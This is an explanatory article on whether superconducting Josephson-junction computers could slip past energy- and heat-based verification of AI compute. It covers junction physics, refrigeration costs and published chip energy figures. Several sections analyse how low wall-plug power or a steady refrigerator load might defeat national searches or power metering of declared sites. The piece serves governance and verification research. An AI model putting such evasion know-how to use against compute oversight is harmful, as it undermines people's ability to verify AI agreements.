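# Would Josephson-junction computers escape energy- and heat-based monitoring of AI compute?

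## Josephson-junction computers and the monitoring of AI compute by power and heat

Josephson-junction computers are digital computers that use superconducting switches called Josephson junctions instead of silicon transistors. Each junction consists of two superconductors with a thin barrier between them. It changes state in about a trillionth of a second and gives off very little heat, but it works only while a refrigerator keeps it near 4 kelvin, four degrees above absolute zero. Laboratories have built 8-bit and 16-bit processors from these junctions, and some research groups and companies now want to build AI hardware with them.

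That prospect matters for proposals to verify international agreements on AI. Several set a compute threshold, an amount of computation or computing capacity above which a rule applies. Such a rule needs a verifier, an outside party that checks compliance. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes compute as "detectable" because large-scale AI development takes so much physical equipment that outsiders can monitor compute more easily than data or algorithms. Electricity use and heat are two of the plainest signs of that equipment. A computer that needs far less energy per operation might use too little electricity and give off too little heat for a verifier to detect or measure.

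Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, state the premise behind energy monitoring. They propose to measure the energy that reaches a data centre and to convert it into an estimate of the floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of AI training) that the site has carried out. Their ground for this is a "direct relationship between energy consumption and FLOPS". As a formula:

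computation = energy × operations per joule

To convert measured energy into an amount of computation, a verifier must know how many operations the hardware performs per joule. For present-day AI data centres this figure is roughly known, because manufacturers publish their chips' performance and power draw. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the draw of 100,000 H100 chips at about 130 megawatts. The H100, an Nvidia AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, and researchers use that capacity as a unit, the H100-equivalent, for any kind of hardware. The conversion is rough even for familiar chips, and Wasil and colleagues warn that coarse energy measurements may reveal only large violations.

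Superconducting hardware would change the number of operations per joule, perhaps greatly. In 2024 imec, a Belgian research institute for chip technology, projected a hundredfold gain in energy efficiency over the best silicon processors. If a whole site achieved that gain, including refrigeration, capacity equal to 100,000 H100s would draw 1.3 megawatts, and a verifier who assumed ordinary chips would estimate that the site had only 1,000. Silicon is also becoming more efficient, but more slowly. Scher and Thiergart cite a rise in chip performance per watt of about 1.6 times a year and count it among the weaknesses of power-based detection. At that rate silicon would need about ten years to gain a factor of 100, and a verifier could update the conversion from power to compute along the way. It is far from certain that a complete superconducting machine would come near a hundredfold gain,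 partly because its refrigerator uses hundreds of watts of electricity for each watt of heat it removes.

### How a Josephson junction works

Superconductivity is the complete loss of electrical resistance in certain materials below a critical temperature. For niobium, the metal in most superconducting chips today, that temperature is about 9 kelvin. The chips usually run at 4.2 kelvin, the temperature of liquid helium. A current in a closed superconducting ring keeps circulating without a battery.

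A superconducting ring can hold magnetic flux (roughly, the total magnetic field through the ring) only in whole multiples of the flux quantum, Φ₀ = h/2e ≈ 2.07 × 10⁻¹⁵ weber, where h is Planck's constant and e is the charge of an electron. This is because a single quantum-mechanical wave describes all the superconducting electrons, and the wave must be in step with itself after one trip round the ring. *Beyond Moore's technologies* (Soloviev, Klenov and colleagues, 2017) describes a simple way to store a bit, in which a ring that holds one flux quantum stands for 1 and an empty ring stands for 0.

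Flux quanta enter and leave the ring through the Josephson junction. Current crosses the junction's barrier without resistance up to a limit called the critical current. When the current exceeds that limit, the junction briefly becomes resistive, one flux quantum slips across, and the junction becomes superconducting again. As the quantum crosses, a voltage pulse appears across the junction, about 2 millivolts high and one picosecond (a trillionth of a second) long. The pulse's shape can vary, but the area under it always equals the flux quantum, 2.07 millivolt-picoseconds.

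Soloviev and colleagues compare the junction to a pendulum, with the current acting as a twisting force. A weak twist only makes the pendulum lean, while a strong enough one carries it over the top, through one full turn and back to rest. Friction absorbs the energy of the fall. In the junction, a resistor does this by turning the energy into heat.

The size of that energy follows from the pulse. Electrical energy is current times voltage, added up over time. During a switch the current is close to the critical current, and the voltage added up over time is the flux quantum, so:

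energy per switch ≈ critical current × flux quantum

For a critical current of 100 microamps, this gives about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, the value in Soloviev and colleagues and in *Deep Neuromorphic Networks with Superconducting Single Flux Quanta* (2023). For 10 microamps, it gives about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, the value in imec's work and in *A Case for Superconducting Accelerators* (2019). The published figures probably differ tenfold only because the writers assumed junctions with different critical currents.

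Thermal noise limits how far designers can lower the critical current. At 4.2 kelvin the noise acts like a stray current of about 0.18 microamps, and Soloviev and colleagues want the critical current to be about a thousand times larger so that junctions do not switch by accident. They therefore take 100 microamps as typical.

One H100 draws 700 watts, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with a verification plan. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, that is 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, enough to switch a 100-microamp junction 3.5 million times. This ratio overstates the junction's advantage, because a single logic operation takes several switches and multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes a great many logic operations. The H100's 700 watts also cover its memory and data movement, while the junction's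 figure covers only the switch, not the refrigerator.

The wires may matter as much as the switches. In a conventional processor, imec explains, much of the power is used to move information between logic and memory, because every signal has to charge a resistive metal line. A superconducting line has no resistance and carries picosecond pulses at close to the speed of light, with almost no loss, over distances much longer than a chip. The advantage is greatest within a single chip. According to *Unconventional compute methods and future challenges for superconducting digital computing* (2025), a review from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, links between chips use more energy per bit, and superconducting circuits still fit few devices into a given area, which makes on-chip memory scarce.

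### SFQ and AQFP logic

Single flux quantum (SFQ) logic represents bits as the small, identical voltage pulses that junctions produce when they switch. Usually, a pulse between two clock ticks means 1 and no pulse means 0. A steady supply current holds each junction at about three quarters of its critical current. The extra current from an arriving flux quantum pushes the junction over that limit, so it switches and passes the quantum to the next junction in the chain. Logic gates also work by adding currents, and a gate emits a pulse only if the combined current at its output junction exceeds the critical value. Practical circuits can run at tens of gigahertz, several times the clock rate of silicon processors.

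Switching produces only part of an SFQ chip's heat. In rapid SFQ (RSFQ), the original and still most common version, resistors distribute the supply current and produce heat even when the circuit is not computing. Soloviev and colleagues put this constant loss at about 800 nanowatts for a typical cell, against 13 nanowatts from switching at 20 gigahertz. An estimate of an RSFQ chip's cold load, the heat it releases inside the refrigerated part of the machine, would therefore be about sixty times too low if it counted only switching energy. Newer variants, including ERSFQ and eSFQ, avoid most of the constant loss by distributing the current through junctions instead.

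The adiabatic quantum flux parametron (AQFP) uses even less energy than SFQ logic but runs more slowly. An SFQ junction loses energy because it switches abruptly from one state to another. An AQFP gate has two neighbouring loops, and its bit depends on which of them holds a flux quantum. An alternating supply current shifts the circuit gradually into one state or the other, so the circuit stays close to its lowest energy and loses little as heat. "Adiabatic" refers to this gradual change. AQFP gates typically run at around 5 gigahertz. *Systematic method to evaluate energy dissipation in adiabatic quantum-flux-parametron logic* (2019) puts the loss per clock cycle below the critical current times the flux quantum, which is the energy lost in one ordinary switch. The same paper reports that engineers cannot work out an AQFP gate's energy use simply by counting its junctions.

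SFQ and AQFP machines are classical computers, not quantum computers. Their parts depend on quantum physics, as transistors do, but each bit is always either 0 or 1. imec describes superconducting digital electronics as "a classical technology" and expects engineers to design it with largely conventional tools. People may confuse these machines with quantum computers because many quantum computers also contain Josephson junctions, and some researchers use SFQ circuits to control those computers.

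Companies are pursuing superconducting AI hardware, but it is at an early stage. Photonics Online's *Great Sky Partners With imec To Develop Next-Generation Superconducting AI Chips*, dated 1 December 2026, announces a partnership to make proof-of-concept chips. Great Sky's design belongs to neither logic family, because it uses analog superconducting circuits that communicate by single particles of light. It would still have to run at cryogenic temperatures.

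### Monitoring methods based on power and heat

Nearly all the electricity that a computer draws leaves the building as heat. A verifier can therefore look for the electricity going in or the heat coming out, and a drop in a site's wall-plug power (all the electricity it uses, including for refrigeration) weakens both signals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements or their verification. Six include satellite surveillance, and five include monitoring of power consumption.

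Satellite photographs can reveal the equipment that supplies and cools a data centre. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* mentions electrical substations as typical of sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. Scher and Thiergart suggest that cooling equipment may be the best way to tell data centres from other industrial buildings, but they doubt that photographs can distinguish AI data centres from other data centres. Aircraft can take closer pictures if the country being photographed permits the flights.

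Infrared images record heat directly. Wasil and colleagues consider them particularly promising for finding hidden sites, because computing hardware gives off a lot of heat that is hard to mask. Scher and Thiergart add another clue, which is that chips running around the clock may keep a building within a narrow range of temperatures all day.

Electricity records offer a similar clue. Koopmanschap and Barten write that an analyst would look for a high, continuous and flat load, since most commercial buildings use much less power at night. Cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges and some factories also have flat loads, so the pattern narrows the search but is not conclusive. Wasil and colleagues distinguish between obtaining grid data through espionage and placing measuring devices on the grid. Scher and Thiergart would also monitor off-grid generation, because some sites generate their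 own power.

Power meters inside a data centre require the owner's cooperation but allow much finer checks. In the simplest check, which Scher and Thiergart call power accounting, an inspector estimates how much electricity the declared chips should draw and compares this with the actual draw. An excess suggests undeclared chips. The expected draw is hard to estimate precisely where a site mixes old and new chips, or AI chips with other kinds.

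Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose checking what AI chips compute as well as the hardware itself. Sensors would record the chips' power use, a verifier would estimate from it how much computing they had done, and the owner's declared workloads would have to add up to that total. This requires a model that predicts how much power a given workload should draw on a given cluster, and they list such a model among the unsolved research problems. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests meters that detect tampering, report remotely and fit existing hardware. Such meters measure energy over time and cannot show what the chips were computing.

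### Undeclared and declared sites

These methods serve two tasks, and power plays a different part in each. One is to find computing sites that nobody has declared to the verifier, and the other is to measure what happens at declared sites. Wasil and colleagues distinguish unauthorised data centres from unauthorised training runs at known ones, and Baker and colleagues separate the search for hidden data centres from the accounting for known ones.

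A verifier searching for undeclared sites has to pick out one building in a whole country, among many others that also draw electricity and shed heat. A site that does the same computing on less wall-plug power is harder to pick out, whatever hardware it uses. Some researchers put limited weight on this kind of search even for silicon chips. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to other evidence, and Scher and Thiergart would rather track the chips from the factory onwards.

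At a declared site, the size of the signal matters much less, since an inspector can install a meter sensitive enough for a small load. The verifier needs to know how many operations the chips perform per joule, and needs their power draw to rise and fall with the work. Very efficient chips are therefore no trouble if the verifier has tested a sample and knows how they behave, but unfamiliar chips are a problem even if they draw a lot of power.

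A superconducting computer could therefore escape one kind of check but not the other. It might draw too little electricity to stand out in a national search, yet be easy to meter once its owner had declared it. Or its refrigerator might draw enough power to make the site easy to find, but so steadily that the meter readings would hardly change when the computer went from idle to busy.

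## What cooling to 4 kelvin costs: thermodynamics and working refrigerators

A computer at 4 kelvin releases as much heat into its surroundings as any other computer with the same wall-plug power. Its refrigerator moves heat from a cold place to a warmer one, and the electricity that drives the refrigerator also turns into heat. If superconducting chips give off 1 watt and the refrigerator uses 300 watts to remove it, 301 watts of heat leave the building at room temperature or slightly above.

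In a helium refrigerator, most of this heat comes out at the compressors, which work at room temperature and may be well away from the chips. Compression heats the helium gas, and oil and water carry that heat away. The gas then cools in heat exchangers and expansion turbines until some of it liquefies. Some of the largest refrigerators of this kind serve the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator at CERN, near Geneva. *Heat recovery at CERN* (Claudet, 2025) gives 200 megawatts as both the laboratory's peak electricity use and the most heat its cooling towers shed. Since January 2026, heat from the cooling water at one LHC site, much of it from the refrigerators, has warmed homes in a nearby French town (Kahle, *Heating homes with the world's largest particle accelerator*).

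The heat that leaves a site depends on how many operations the site performs and on the total energy per operation, including refrigeration, so the temperature of the chips does not in itself matter to a verifier.

### The Carnot minimum

Two laws of thermodynamics fix the least electricity that a refrigerator can use, and Claudet, in *LHC Cryogenics design and operation*, derives it from them. Energy is conserved, so the heat released at room temperature equals the heat removed from the cold part plus the refrigerator's work. Entropy cannot decrease overall. A flow of heat carries entropy equal to the heat divided by the absolute temperature, so the heat released divided by room temperature must be at least as large as the heat removed divided by the cold temperature. Together these give:

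work ≥ heat removed × (T_warm − T_cold) / T_cold

For a room at 300 kelvin and chips at 4.2 kelvin, the factor is (300 − 4.2) / 4.2, or about 70. Even an ideal refrigerator would therefore use about 70 watts for each watt of heat it removed, a limit called the Carnot minimum.

The minimum power needed to remove one watt of heat rises steeply towards absolute zero. It is 2.9 watts at 77 kelvin (the temperature of liquid nitrogen), 14 watts at 20 kelvin and 166 watts at 1.8 kelvin. Designers therefore try to intercept heat before it reaches the coldest part of the machine. *Cryogenic Refrigeration Efficiency Over a Large Range of Temperature* (Haberstroh, 2024) recommends doing this with shields at about 80 and 20 kelvin, although they make the refrigerator more complicated.

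### Overheads of working refrigerators

The best helium plants use three to four times the Carnot minimum. Each of the LHC's eight main refrigerators provides 18 kilowatts of cooling at 4.5 kelvin and draws 4.2 megawatts, which Claudet gives as 230 watts of electricity per watt of cooling. The 18 kilowatts is an equivalent figure, because the plants also cool some parts of the accelerator to higher temperatures. Lebrun (2026), in *Cryogenics and the use of superfluid helium in high-energy particle accelerators*, puts the LHC refrigerators' efficiency at 28 percent of the Carnot ideal. The plant at HERA, an older accelerator in Hamburg, set an efficiency record in its day, and he gives its figure as 280 watts per watt.

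SLAC, a US national laboratory in California, has two similar plants for its LCLS-II X-ray source. *First-Year Operation Overview of the SLAC LCLS-II Cryoplant* (Fauve, Apte and colleagues, 2025) gives one plant's capacity as 18 kilowatts at 4.5 kelvin and its normal power draw as 4.0 megawatts, or about 220 watts of electricity per watt of cooling. At 2 kelvin, the same plant provides only 4 kilowatts of cooling, so it needs about 1,000 watts per watt. The plant also uses 5,000 kilograms of liquid nitrogen a day. At roughly half a kilowatt-hour per kilogram, making that nitrogen adds only about 100 kilowatts, drawn at the supplier's factory and therefore not measured by SLAC's electricity meter.

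Small refrigerators are much less efficient. *Superconductor Digital Electronics* (2016) gives an efficiency of 20 percent of Carnot for the largest helium liquefiers from the manufacturer Linde, which draw about 400 kilowatts, and only 2 percent for pulse-tube coolers that remove 1.5 watts. Pulse-tube coolers are compact machines, used in many laboratories, that cool by sending pressure waves through helium gas. At 2 percent of Carnot, a cooler draws about 3,500 watts for each watt of heat it removes. *Enabling Technologies for Scalable Superconducting Quantum Computing* (2025) gives a lower figure of about 1,500 watts per watt for pulse-tube coolers that draw 10 to 15 kilowatts.

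| Refrigerator | Cooling | Electricity | Watts used per watt removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LCLS-II plant (Fauve and colleagues) | 18 kW at 4.5 K | 4.0 MW, plus liquid nitrogen | about 220 |
| LHC plant (Claudet) | 18 kW at 4.5 K | 4.2 MW | 230 |
| Large Linde liquefier (*Superconductor Digital Electronics*) | about 1.1 kW at 4.2 K | 400 kW | about 350 |
| Larger pulse-tube coolers (*Enabling Technologies for Scalable Superconducting Quantum Computing*) | several watts | 10–15 kW | about 1,500 |
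| Small pulse-tube cooler (*Superconductor Digital Electronics*) | 1.5 W at 4.2 K | about 5 kW | about 3,500 |

Other published values fall inside this range. *Cryostat Design* (2015) gives about 360 watts per watt for a modern large plant at 4.2 kelvin, and *Considerations for neuromorphic supercomputing in semiconducting and superconducting optoelectronic hardware* (2021) assumes 1,000 for the smaller systems in most laboratories.

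Claudet's comparison of many refrigerators shows that their efficiency relative to Carnot depends on their size and hardly at all on the temperature they reach. One reason is that a large plant can cool its helium in many small steps. Each of HERA's refrigerators has 14 heat exchangers and 7 turbines, which keep the warm and cold gas streams close in temperature, so little work is wasted. So much equipment would not be worthwhile in a cooler for a single laboratory. Heat leaks also matter less in a large machine, because they grow with its surface while its capacity grows with its volume. Buyers of large plants also have more to gain from efficiency. CERN compared bids for the LHC refrigerators by their price plus the cost of ten years' electricity, measured the consumption on delivery, and adjusted the final payment accordingly.

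Besides the high overhead, a small superconducting computer has to deal with heat that flows in through the cables and supports connecting the cold chips to the warm room. The refrigerator has to remove this heat even when the computer is idle. Joshi (2025), in *Status and Outlook of Cryogenic Cooling for Compute*, a presentation from the US defence research agency DARPA, warns that this heat limits how much power is left for the chips.

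*First Practical Experiences Integrating Quantum Computers with HPC Resources* (Mansfield, Echavarria and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 20-qubit quantum computer at the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre in Germany draws at most 30 kilowatts. It reaches that peak while cooling down, before it can calculate anything. The machine works at 0.01 kelvin, far colder than SFQ logic needs, so its power use is a poor guide to the overhead at 4 kelvin. But it shows that a small cryogenic computer's electricity use depends mainly on its refrigerator and support equipment. Thirty kilowatts would run about 43 H100 chips, and a single cabinet of a conventional supercomputer can draw 140 kilowatts. A 30-kilowatt site would be hard to find from its power use or heat, whatever its chips were made of.

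### The break-even condition

A superconducting computer saves energy only if its refrigerator and its room-temperature parts do not use up what its chips save. For each operation:

CMOS energy > cold energy × cooling overhead + energy of the room-temperature parts

The cold energy is all the energy that ends up as heat at 4 kelvin, including the operation's share of heat leaks. The room-temperature parts include power supplies, control electronics and any memory outside the refrigerator.

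The H100 uses 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. With the LHC's cooling overhead of 230 and no room-temperature parts, a superconducting machine would match that if it dissipated 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per operation at 4 kelvin. That is enough for about 15,000 switches of a 100-microamp junction, a fairly generous allowance. A hundredfold saving, which imec projects for its own design, would allow only about 150 switches, and a single 16-bit multiplication would probably exceed that. Saving that much would require junctions with much lower critical currents or a logic family that loses less energy per switch.

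Room-temperature parts also limit the energy saving. If they use a tenth as much energy as the whole CMOS machine, the saving cannot exceed a factor of ten, however efficient the cold chips are. For a hundredfold saving, the room-temperature parts must use less than 1 percent of the CMOS machine's energy.

The cost of cooling can cancel even a large gain in chip efficiency. Joshi considers a 5-megawatt data centre whose silicon chips become 45 times more efficient when liquid nitrogen cools them to 77 kelvin. The chips would then draw only 111 kilowatts, but the nitrogen would cost about 4.4 million dollars a year, as much as the electricity did before. His calculation leaves out heat leaks, and cooling to 4 kelvin takes far more work per watt of heat removed than cooling to 77 kelvin.

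### The JASON estimates of 2012

The most useful breakdown by task is in *Superconducting Computing* (Eardley, Garwin and colleagues, 2012), a study for the National Security Agency by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. The agency released it in 2020. The study compared SFQ logic with the CMOS chips of the time, assuming a cooling overhead of 300 watts per watt. In the table below, 28 and 7 nanometres are names of CMOS manufacturing generations, an attojoule (aJ) is 10⁻¹⁸ joules and a femtojoule (fJ) is a thousand attojoules.

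| Task | CMOS, 28 nm | CMOS, 7 nm (projected) | SFQ, cold energy | SFQ, with cooling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operate one logic gate | 200 aJ | 35 aJ | 0.4 aJ | 120 aJ |
| Move one bit 1 mm | 100 fJ | 70 fJ | under 1 fJ | under 1 fJ |
| Read 32 bits from an 8-kilobyte memory | 5,000 fJ | 875 fJ | 0.16 fJ | 50 fJ |
| Write 32 bits to the same memory | 5,000 fJ | 875 fJ | 5 fJ | 1,500 fJ |

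Refrigeration removes most of the SFQ logic gate's energy advantage. At 4 kelvin the gate uses 500 times less energy than the 28-nanometre CMOS gate, but only 1.7 times less once refrigeration is included. That total is more than three times the energy projected for a 7-nanometre CMOS gate. The SFQ gate would still need 92 attojoules with the LHC's refrigeration overhead of 230, and 600 with a laboratory cooler's overhead of 1,500. CMOS has since gone beyond the 7-nanometre generation, so these figures give no reason to expect a large saving from logic alone.

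Moving data is different because superconducting lines lose almost no energy. By JASON's figures, moving data one millimetre takes at least 100 times less energy than in the 28-nanometre chips, and at least 70 times less than in the 7-nanometre projection, even with cooling included. Reading memory takes 100 times less energy than in the 28-nanometre chips and about 17 times less than in the projection, largely because much of the energy in a CMOS memory goes into its data lines and control circuits.

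The figures for memory are less certain than those for wires because they describe Josephson magnetic memory, which was still under development in 2012. It stores bits in tiny magnets and reads them with Josephson junctions. Writing takes much more energy than reading because it needs currents strong enough to flip the magnets. With cooling included, a write uses less energy than in 28-nanometre CMOS, by a factor of 3.3, but more than is projected for 7-nanometre CMOS.

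The energy saved on a whole computation therefore depends on its mix of tasks. For example, a job might read one 32-bit number, move it a millimetre, perform a thousand gate operations on it and write a 32-bit result. On JASON's figures, this would use about 13,400 femtojoules in 28-nanometre CMOS and about 1,700 in SFQ with cooling included, so CMOS would use about eight times as much energy. If the result did not have to go back to memory, CMOS would use about forty times as much. Neural networks that reuse fixed weights read them far more often than they write them, which would favour superconducting hardware if the weights fitted into cold memory.

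They may well not fit, because Eardley and colleagues expected purely superconducting memory to hold about a hundred times fewer bits per unit of area than DRAM, the standard main memory of computers. A petabyte would need 10,000 square metres of chips, compared with 100 for DRAM. The chips give off so little heat that engineers could stack them into about 10 cubic metres, but someone would still have to manufacture all 10,000 square metres. If most of the memory stays at room temperature instead, the energy it uses counts towards the last term of the break-even condition.

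A 2008 DARPA study that Eardley and colleagues cite shows how much power data movement can use. The study first estimated that a CMOS supercomputer performing 10¹⁸ operations per second would need 67 megawatts. The estimate rose to 480 megawatts when the designers reconsidered the energy needed to move data between processors and memory. A superconducting machine could save a lot of energy in moving data, but comparatively little in the logic.

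In 2012, JASON recommended against building a large general-purpose superconducting computer because its members thought SFQ logic was unlikely to beat CMOS in speed or energy within ten years.

### Landauer's limit

Cooling a chip lowers the minimum heat it must release to erase a bit. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that this minimum is k × T × ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. It is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin and 4.0 × 10⁻²³ joules at 4.2 kelvin, about 71 times less, before counting the energy needed for refrigeration.

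An ideal refrigerator takes all of this back. Removing the heat costs another (T_warm − T_cold) / T_cold times as much energy, so the total for one erased bit is:

k × T_cold × ln 2 × [1 + (T_warm − T_cold) / T_cold] = k × T_warm × ln 2

With an ideal refrigerator, the cold temperature cancels out, and the minimum electricity needed to erase a bit is the same as at room temperature. With a real refrigerator that uses 230 watts of electricity per watt of heat removed, erasing a bit at 4.2 kelvin takes at least 9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, about three times the room-temperature limit. Logic that never erases information could in principle avoid Landauer's limit, but it could do so at any temperature.

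Neither SFQ nor CMOS logic is close to Landauer's minimum energy. JASON's SFQ gate uses about 10,000 times the minimum at 4.2 kelvin. Including the electricity for refrigeration, it uses about 40,000 times the room-temperature minimum. The corresponding figures are 70,000 for the 28-nanometre CMOS gate and 12,000 for the 7-nanometre projection.

Thermal noise sets a minimum switching energy for SFQ logic that is far above Landauer's limit. Eardley and colleagues required a chip with a million junctions to run for 30 years without an error from thermal noise. The energy barrier that prevents accidental switching must then be at least 60 kT. For a junction under a typical steady supply current, this means a switching energy of about 1,100 kT, or 0.06 attojoules at 4 kelvin, which is about 1,600 times Landauer's minimum. The switching energy they assumed, 0.1 attojoules, was already close to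 this value.

The minimum energy per switch also rises in proportion to temperature. Some superconductors work at 77 kelvin, where refrigeration takes much less energy, but Eardley and colleagues point out that the junctions would need correspondingly more energy per switch, which would undo the advantage. The low temperature makes lossless wires and small pulses possible, but it doesn't itself save energy.

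### A helium plant seen from outside

A large superconducting computer would need an industrial refrigeration plant like the one at SLAC. *LCLS-II Helium Refrigeration System* (Fauve, 2023) describes a building 75 metres long, 25 wide and 11 high that houses two refrigerators. Each has five working compressors, with motors of 600 to 1,800 kilowatts, and a large spare. Four cooling towers, with a fifth in reserve, can reject about 10 megawatts of heat, and 1,000 cubic metres of water pass through the system every hour. Four large transformers supply the electricity. Six tanks of 110 cubic metres each hold helium gas, and smaller ones hold liquid helium and liquid nitrogen.

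Much of this equipment would look familiar to an analyst who searches for data centres, which also have transformers and cooling towers. The helium tanks are more distinctive. Operators use them to keep the gas when liquid helium warms up and expands enormously. One of the LHC's refrigeration sites has 3,000 cubic metres of gas storage, according to CERN's *P18*, a description of the site. A computer would probably need less, because the LHC's 135 tonnes of helium fill magnets and pipes around a 27-kilometre ring. SLAC's 700-metre accelerator uses 4 tonnes.

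Heat leaves a helium plant at modest temperatures. Claudet gives about 60 °C for the heat from CERN's compressors, and the water reaching the laboratory's cooling towers is about 30 °C. An infrared image would show warm towers and compressor halls, much as at any plant of similar power, but no sign of the 4-kelvin equipment, which sits inside vacuum insulation.

Helium compressors also make noise. Fauve and colleagues report that SLAC stations its operators beside the plant partly so that they can hear changes in the compressors, turbines and valves. The noise is therefore useful at close range, but this doesn't show how far it carries beyond the fence.

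A plant of this kind can also cool an accelerator or a fusion experiment, so finding one does not show that it serves a computer. But needing one would make a large superconducting site harder to hide. For the hypothetical 100,000 H100-equivalents running on 1.3 megawatts, the refrigerator would still be about a third as large as one of SLAC's, with compressors in the hundreds of kilowatts and correspondingly large cooling equipment. A small machine would not need equipment on this scale. The Leibniz quantum computer, for example, is about 4.5 metres long and 3 metres high, and it uses the cooling water and electricity of an existing computing centre.

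### How the power draw follows the cold load

Refrigerators run continuously, even when the equipment they cool is idle. At SLAC, the liquid helium could boil away within 5 to 10 hours of a failure, and the plant was then out of service for five days on average. Its operators therefore keep it running at all times, with staff on site around the clock. This creates the kind of high, steady load that analysts look for in electricity records.

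How the plant is controlled determines whether its power draw also reflects what the cold equipment is doing. Older helium compressors ran at full output whatever the demand, or at best at a few fixed levels, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Cryogenics*. A plant with such compressors has to get rid of the cooling it does not need. The *Belle II Technical Design Report* (2010), for a particle detector in Japan, describes a 120-watt electric heater that constantly warms the liquid helium for this reason. If the detector's magnet gave off 50 watts more, the operators could turn the heater down by 50 watts and the compressors would draw as much power as before. The heater wastes considerable power, since cutting it by 90 watts would allow the plant to save 90 kilowatts.

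Newer plants can adjust their output to the demand for cooling. *The Continuous Electron Beam Accelerator Facility at 12 GeV* (2024) describes a method, developed at Jefferson Lab in Virginia, that raises and lowers the helium pressure to match that demand. The compressors' output pressure can vary between 6.5 and 19.5 bar while the plant's efficiency stays nearly constant, so its electricity use rises and falls with the cooling load. SLAC's plants use the same design. Air Liquide's refrigerators for the LHC can also run at reduced capacity on less electricity, according to *Two large 18 kW (equivalent capacity of 4.5 K) helium refrigerators*. CERN has also switched off whole refrigerators when half of the ring could be cooled with fewer, saving about 4 megawatts for each.

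Even the power draw of these plants would reflect a computer's activity only as an average over time, because liquid helium absorbs short bursts of heat by boiling a little faster. The heat from the chips may also hardly change. In a typical RSFQ chip, the constant loss is about sixty times the loss from switching, so going from idle to fully busy would raise its heat by less than 2 percent. Even if the refrigerator followed that change perfectly, its power draw would also rise by less than 2 percent, leaving little for a power meter to measure. The heat of ERSFQ and AQFP chips should depend more on the work they do, although heat leaking in from the room would still add a steady background.

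## Energy measured on superconducting chips built so far

IBM ran the first large programme to build a Josephson-junction computer. *Between research and development* (Mody, 2016) traces its growth from a single researcher in the mid-1960s to a peak of about 125 people and 20 million dollars a year. The US National Security Agency paid about a quarter of the cost. IBM's gates had to reset at the end of every clock cycle, and occasionally one failed to. A second internal review found that fixing this would slow the chips down, that the memory cells were unlikely to shrink much further, and that silicon was harder to beat than IBM had hoped. The company cancelled the programme on 23 September 1983. SFQ logic, which came later, avoids the reset problem because its junctions return to the superconducting state by themselves. But early SFQ circuits constantly dissipated a lot of power in their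 supply resistors, and many new chips still do.

Several groups have since built processors and neural-network circuits that compute correctly in tests, often at very high clock rates. The energy figures are weaker evidence because they come largely from circuit models. Figures that include cooling multiply the chip's heat by an assumed overhead.

### AQFP processors and multipliers

The best-known AQFP chip is MANA, a 4-bit microprocessor with more than 20,000 junctions that Ayala and colleagues at Yokohama National University described in 2021. They tested its functions at low speed and ran its data-processing part, on a separate chip, at up to 2.5 gigahertz. They put the loss at 1.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules per junction per operation before cooling, which would be 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules with a cooling overhead of 1,000. They also estimated that AQFP logic is about 80 times as efficient as 7-nanometre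 CMOS with cooling included. That estimate compares switching devices and was not measured on a complete computer with its refrigerator, main memory and control electronics.

*Progress towards high-density superconductor digital logic* (Johnson, 2025) is a newer paper that compares AQFP arithmetic and superconducting data links with 5-nanometre CMOS. It comes from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which makes superconducting chips for many US research groups. Its ratios imply a cooling overhead of about 1,000, which is used to calculate the last column below.

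| Operation | 5 nm CMOS | Superconducting, without cooling | Superconducting, with cooling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add two 4-bit numbers | 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ J | 8 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ J |
| Multiply two 4-bit numbers | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ J | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ J | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ J |
| Transfer one bit | 10⁻¹³ J | 10⁻¹⁹ J | 10⁻¹⁶ J |

Including the energy used for cooling, the advantage is about a hundredfold for arithmetic and a thousandfold for moving data. JASON's 2012 estimate for SFQ gates was less than twofold.

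Yokohama National University has built a 1,624-junction multiplier that fits these figures. Johnson gives its energy as about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules per multiplication at 1 gigahertz, or 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules with the same overhead for cooling. If it completes a billion multiplications a second, it releases 0.6 nanowatts of heat. A laboratory cooler would draw its usual few kilowatts whether or not the multiplier was working.

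A hundredfold saving on arithmetic alone would not cut a whole AI chip's energy use a hundredfold. Johnson lists Nvidia's GB200, which combines two Blackwell processors, at 20 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and 2,700 watts, or about 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. If these are 4-bit operations, half of them additions and half multiplications, arithmetic would use less than a fifth of that energy by his CMOS figures. Most of the rest presumably goes to memory, data movement and control. No group has built an AQFP chip large enough to test the savings in those areas on a realistic AI workload.

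### SPINIC, a neural-network chip from 2026

SPINIC is a neuromorphic chip, whose circuits imitate nerve cells and exchange short pulses, or spikes. Josephson junctions suit this approach because they produce pulses naturally. *Programmable superconducting neuron with dual-timescale plasticity for ultra-efficient neuromorphic computing* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron made from a superconducting loop with two junctions and a resistor. Each incoming pulse adds current to the loop, and the resistor drains it over tens of picoseconds. If enough pulses arrive in quick succession, the current exceeds the second junction's limit and the neuron fires.

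Synapses, the connections between neurons, have adjustable strengths called weights. All SFQ pulses have the same area, so SPINIC's synapses represent a weight by how many pulses, from 1 to 20, they send out for each one they receive. The junctions' supply currents set this number, so the chip needs no separate memory for its weights.

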